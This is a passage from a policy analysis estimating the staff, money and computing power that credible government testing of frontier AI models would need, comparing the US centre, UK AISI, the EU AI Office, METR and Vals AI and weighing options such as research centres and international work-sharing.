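Making audits compulsory would not necessarily make them more thorough. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, argues that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Gujarat's experience supports both arguments. The law there had required audits for years, but most of the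 reports were worthless until somebody changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their readings.

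## How many people and how much money would credible testing need?

No matter how a country arranges outside audits, its government still has to judge the auditors' reports and find out quickly whether warnings about a model are true. The United States gives its testing centre about $10 million a year for this work and several other jobs.

### What governments and evaluators have now

Published budget figures for the centre, now CAISSI and formerly CAISI, differ because only some include a loan. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the congressional spending deal for fiscal 2026 included up to $10 million for the centre, out of $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, NIST. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* also gives $10 million, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer gives about $15 million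 for this year because it includes part of a $10 million loan, split across two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. UK AISI has almost six times as much money by that count, and more than three times the staff.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) receives £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. That is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, so both comparisons are roughly right.

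| Body | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year; £120 million more announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | A 2025 tender for about €9 million of outside help with model safety | More than 125 in 2025, only some of them working on model safety |
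| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026; $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 | Fewer than 50 full-time staff |
| Vals AI | A $40 million funding round in August 2026 | About 30, up from eight at the start of the year |

None of these sums is purely a testing budget. UK AISI also researches how to make models safer and funds outside researchers. Vals AI mostly measures how well models do the work of particular industries. The figures for METR and Vals AI come from CNBC, and METR may spend its commitments over several years. Even so, METR, a non-profit, raised about seven times as much in six months as Congress gives the US centre in a year.

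The difference in resources may already affect results. Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence at best, because developers write these documents and may have left out findings that CAISI reported.

### A workload estimate

At a House hearing in July, Representative Jay Obernolte said CAISI would eventually need closer to $100 million a year. He had earlier withdrawn an amendment for that amount, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A rough calculation can still show whether credible testing needs closer to 10 testers or 100.

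Suppose six developers each release five models a year. Testers examine each model in four risk areas, such as hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and manipulation, and each area takes six person-weeks. That makes

6 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 720 person-weeks

If a tester works 45 weeks a year, the government needs 16 of them.

The published evidence suggests that these inputs are too low. Anthropic had released at least five models in 2026 by early September. Before Fable 5 launched, testers from several organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Even 2,000 hours is 50 person-weeks, twice what the estimate allows for testing one model in all four areas, and it does not include measuring the model's capabilities.

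The 720 person-weeks also leave out much of the work a government would want. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how much labor an incident inquiry takes. Three people worked on it for about four weeks, or up to 12 person-weeks, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded several important questions. The other additions in the table are guesses.

| Work | Assumption | Person-weeks a year |
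|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | 30 releases × 4 areas × 6 weeks | 720 |
| Retests | Half the releases, at half the effort | 180 |
| Safeguard tests | 30 releases × 8 weeks | 240 |
| Incident inquiries | 12 inquiries × 12 weeks | 144 |
| Company audits | 6 companies × 30 weeks | 180 |
| Checks of outside reports | 60 reports × 1 week | 60 |
| New tasks and test software | 2 people in each of 4 areas | 360 |
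| Total | | 1,884 |

This comes to about 42 testers. If capability tests took 12 person-weeks per area instead of six, the total would rise to about 62. Both figures are plausible given that UK AISI has 100 or more technical staff, who also do research.

Testers need managers, lawyers, security officers and engineers. With one of these support staff for every two testers, a team of 42 testers would need a total staff of 63. At an assumed $300,000 each for pay, offices and security, they would cost about $19 million a year. Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law would authorise $20 million, so staff costs would use almost all of it and leave little for running tests.

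### The cost of running the tests

Evaluations used to be cheap to run but have become more expensive. In 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis spent about $110 running seven common benchmarks on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about $2,770 on o1, a newer model that reasoned at length in writing before answering. Testing agents costs even more, because one attempt can last for days.

UK AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated attacks. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that uses them all costs $1,000. Ten attempts leave a wide margin of error, and halving it takes 40 attempts, or $40,000, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. Testing 30 releases a year on five such simulations, with 40 attempts each, would cost $6 million.

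Inquiries also need computing power. METR's team used about $400,000 in free credits to analyse the Hugging Face records, so 12 inquiries on that scale would add $4.8 million. With staff, the total comes to about $30 million a year. This is slightly more than the $28 million the Trump administration has requested for CAISSI, and it excludes standards and the centre's other work.

Developers often cover part of the cost with free credits. In October OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for British work on biological threats, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is more than the government's new money for UK AISI, but the credits are not for testing the two companies' models. For those tests, a government should pay the full cost itself or get credits under a contract that the developer cannot cancel.

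UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. It shares them with other users, so the £1.5 billion is not part of its budget. The facilities are useful for testing open-weight models, but less so for closed models, which usually run on their developers' servers.

### Three launches in three days

An average of 16 testers would be enough if developers spaced their launches evenly, but Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all released or began releasing models between 1 and 3 September 2026. Under the assumptions above, capability tests of three models take 72 person-weeks, so the number of testers needed depends on how early the developers hand the models over.

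| Access before launch | Testers needed for three models |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 17 |
| Two weeks | 36 |
| One week | 72 |

If a developer gives the government 30 days of access instead of one week, the government therefore needs to hire about 55 fewer people. The June executive order leaves that choice to the developer. Longer access is the cheapest way to expand testing, though the developer bears the cost if it has to delay the launch.

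The table also overstates how easily people can share the work. With four testers in each area, the cyber specialists would need four and a half weeks for three models, and the biologists could do little to help them. Six people also can't always do one person's six weeks of work in one week, because testers choose their next prompts after seeing how the model responded to the last ones.

Launches would sometimes cluster even if developers ignored each other. With 30 launches a year at random times, there is about an 11% chance that three or more will fall in a given fortnight. Developers may also hurry to answer a rival's launch, which makes clustering more likely.

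An office that hired enough people for its busiest week would have idle testers for much of the year, though they could use the time to write new tasks. It could manage with fewer people by giving every model a short test and giving a long one only to those that looked unusually capable, but it might then miss a model that underperformed in the short test.

### Specialists, secure rooms and harder tasks

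Hiring people qualified to test models takes longer than getting money. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the July hearing that these people could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to the government for "tours of duty". FedScoop reports that he agreed CAISI could use more resources.

Tours of duty would bring in people who know how frontier models work, but many would come from the companies they had to test and expect to return to them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for auditors who come from AI companies or leave to join them. If government testers had to wait a year before and after a two-year tour, they would be out of the industry for four years, which few well-paid engineers would accept. A shorter wait, with a ban on testing one's former employer, might be a reasonable compromise.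 Hiring from AI companies can also be politically difficult. Transformer attributes the departure of a CAISI director after four days partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher.

The UK's experience suggests that governments can compete for such people. UK AISI's chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. CAISI also has strong staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

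Testers who work on the classified US benchmark need security clearances, which can take months, and rooms approved for classified work. The developer's staff also need clearances to be told why their model crossed the threshold. For biology tests, someone who is good at drawing abilities out of a language model rarely knows at which step in growing a virus most beginners fail, so an institute usually has to hire two people and have them work together.

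Evaluators also run out of good tasks as models improve. To measure how hard a long task is, they pay skilled people to attempt it. Having three people attempt each of 20 tasks, at 40 hours per attempt, takes 2,400 hours, or 60 person-weeks. The slowest rate in AISI's cyber results is a doubling every 91 days in the length of task that models can handle. Even at that rate, the tasks would need to be 16 times as long after a year, and setting human baselines for them would take 960 person-weeks, more than all the capability tests in the first estimate. Evaluators will probably have to use fewer long tasks, accept rougher estimates of difficulty, or test models on real software whose flaws nobody yet knows.

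Reading the transcripts of test runs also takes time. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, told AP that testers used to check only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent that books the right flight can still make a serious mistake along the way, and testers can find it only in the full record of the agent's steps. METR's team received roughly 1,300 transcripts. At one hour each, one person would need more than 32 weeks of full-time work to read them. AI models can do much of this reading, but people still have to check a sample.

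### What a government must be able to do itself

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology non-profit, asked AP what role government testing plays if companies also hire outside evaluators. A government could leave most of the 1,884 person-weeks to others, but it cannot sensibly let them decide whether to act on a finding. To decide well, it needs to keep three abilities.

A testing body needs a few experienced people who can judge outside reports within hours, including at weekends. They must notice when a jailbreak report omits the number of failed attempts, or when a capability claim rests on tasks that every recent model can do.

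The testing office also has to replicate findings quickly. In June, officials had less than a day between Amazon's warning and their demand to Anthropic. An office that still has to negotiate access and find a virologist cannot meet such a deadline. It needs, in advance, accounts with every major developer, access to versions of their models with the safeguards off, unpublished test tasks, and rival models' scores on those tasks for comparison.

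Finally, the government has to check its auditors' work, partly by repeating some of their tests. People who have never run an evaluation are unlikely to notice that an auditor gave up too early. The government's testers therefore need to run some full evaluations every year to keep their skills, even if contractors could do them all.

With three specialists in each of the four areas, two would usually be available when one was ill or on leave. Adding three engineers, three people to check audits and two to handle incoming reports gives a minimum of about 20 testers and technical staff. Ten support staff, at the same assumed cost per person, would bring the bill to $9 million a year. CAISI's current appropriation would cover that, leaving about $1 million for computing power and nothing for standards or studying Chinese models.

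### Larger institutes

The simplest way to add testing capacity is to enlarge existing institutes. Britain pledged £240 million to UK AISI in its 2025 spending review, according to Out-Law News. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that it announced another £120 million in October 2026. If the government spreads the new money over three years, UK AISI's budget will grow by about 60%.

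The US increase is less certain. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The money would pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysing Chinese models. The same request would cut the total budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, by 28%, not counting projects that members of Congress had added.

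Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). The Senate committee's summary of its draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for the centre. Obernolte's bill would not settle the centre's funding either, because it authorises spending but Congress would still have to provide the money.

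Money alone would not have given CAISI more influence over the June order. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote economic growth. One possible home is the Energy Department, which has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A move might give the centre more influence, but it would take up staff time when there are already too few testers.

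### Federally funded research centres

The United States could also use federally funded research and development centres, which already have cleared staff and secure rooms. Universities and non-profits run these centres under long-term government contracts. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate some of the centres as assessors under the June executive order. Her candidates are parts of MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

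Liu objects that the NSA director both helps set the secret standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The research centres would provide that outside check, and federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use. The centres do not depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work.

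The main weakness of the proposal is that the assessors depend on the government. Given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an assessor that relies on Pentagon contracts might hesitate to find that an Anthropic model was safe, or that a model the Pentagon wanted was dangerous. It would help to publish the assessors' methods and let a civilian agency sponsor some of the assessors.

Liu concedes that another layer of assessment takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff and facilities. That is plausible for cyber tests, which are all that the order covers. It is less clear that these centres know how to get a frontier model to perform at its best. A week spent handing over results would also be a large part of a 30-day review.

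### Buying expertise and sharing the work

A government can hire private evaluators for busy periods or rare specialities. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where no single auditor has all the skills needed, and the EU's tender takes a similar approach. But there are few evaluators to hire. The 16 testers in the first estimate equal about a third of METR's full-time staff, and the best-known evaluators already work with the developers, which may disqualify some of them under the EU's independence rules. A government that pays for training and offers contracts lasting several years would eventually increase the number of evaluators, while short emergency contracts would mostly move existing evaluators from one job to another.

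Sharing work between countries saves more. If two institutes split the 720 person-weeks of capability tests evenly, and each repeats a quarter of the other's work as a check, each needs 10 testers instead of 16. Britain and the United States already have a memorandum on sharing research and tests.

The savings depend on the American and British governments continuing to trust each other. They may be unable to share classified results, and each may want to protect its own companies. In June, the United States restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If it had already been relying on Britain for half its testing, the order would have cut off the British testers unless it included an exception for them.
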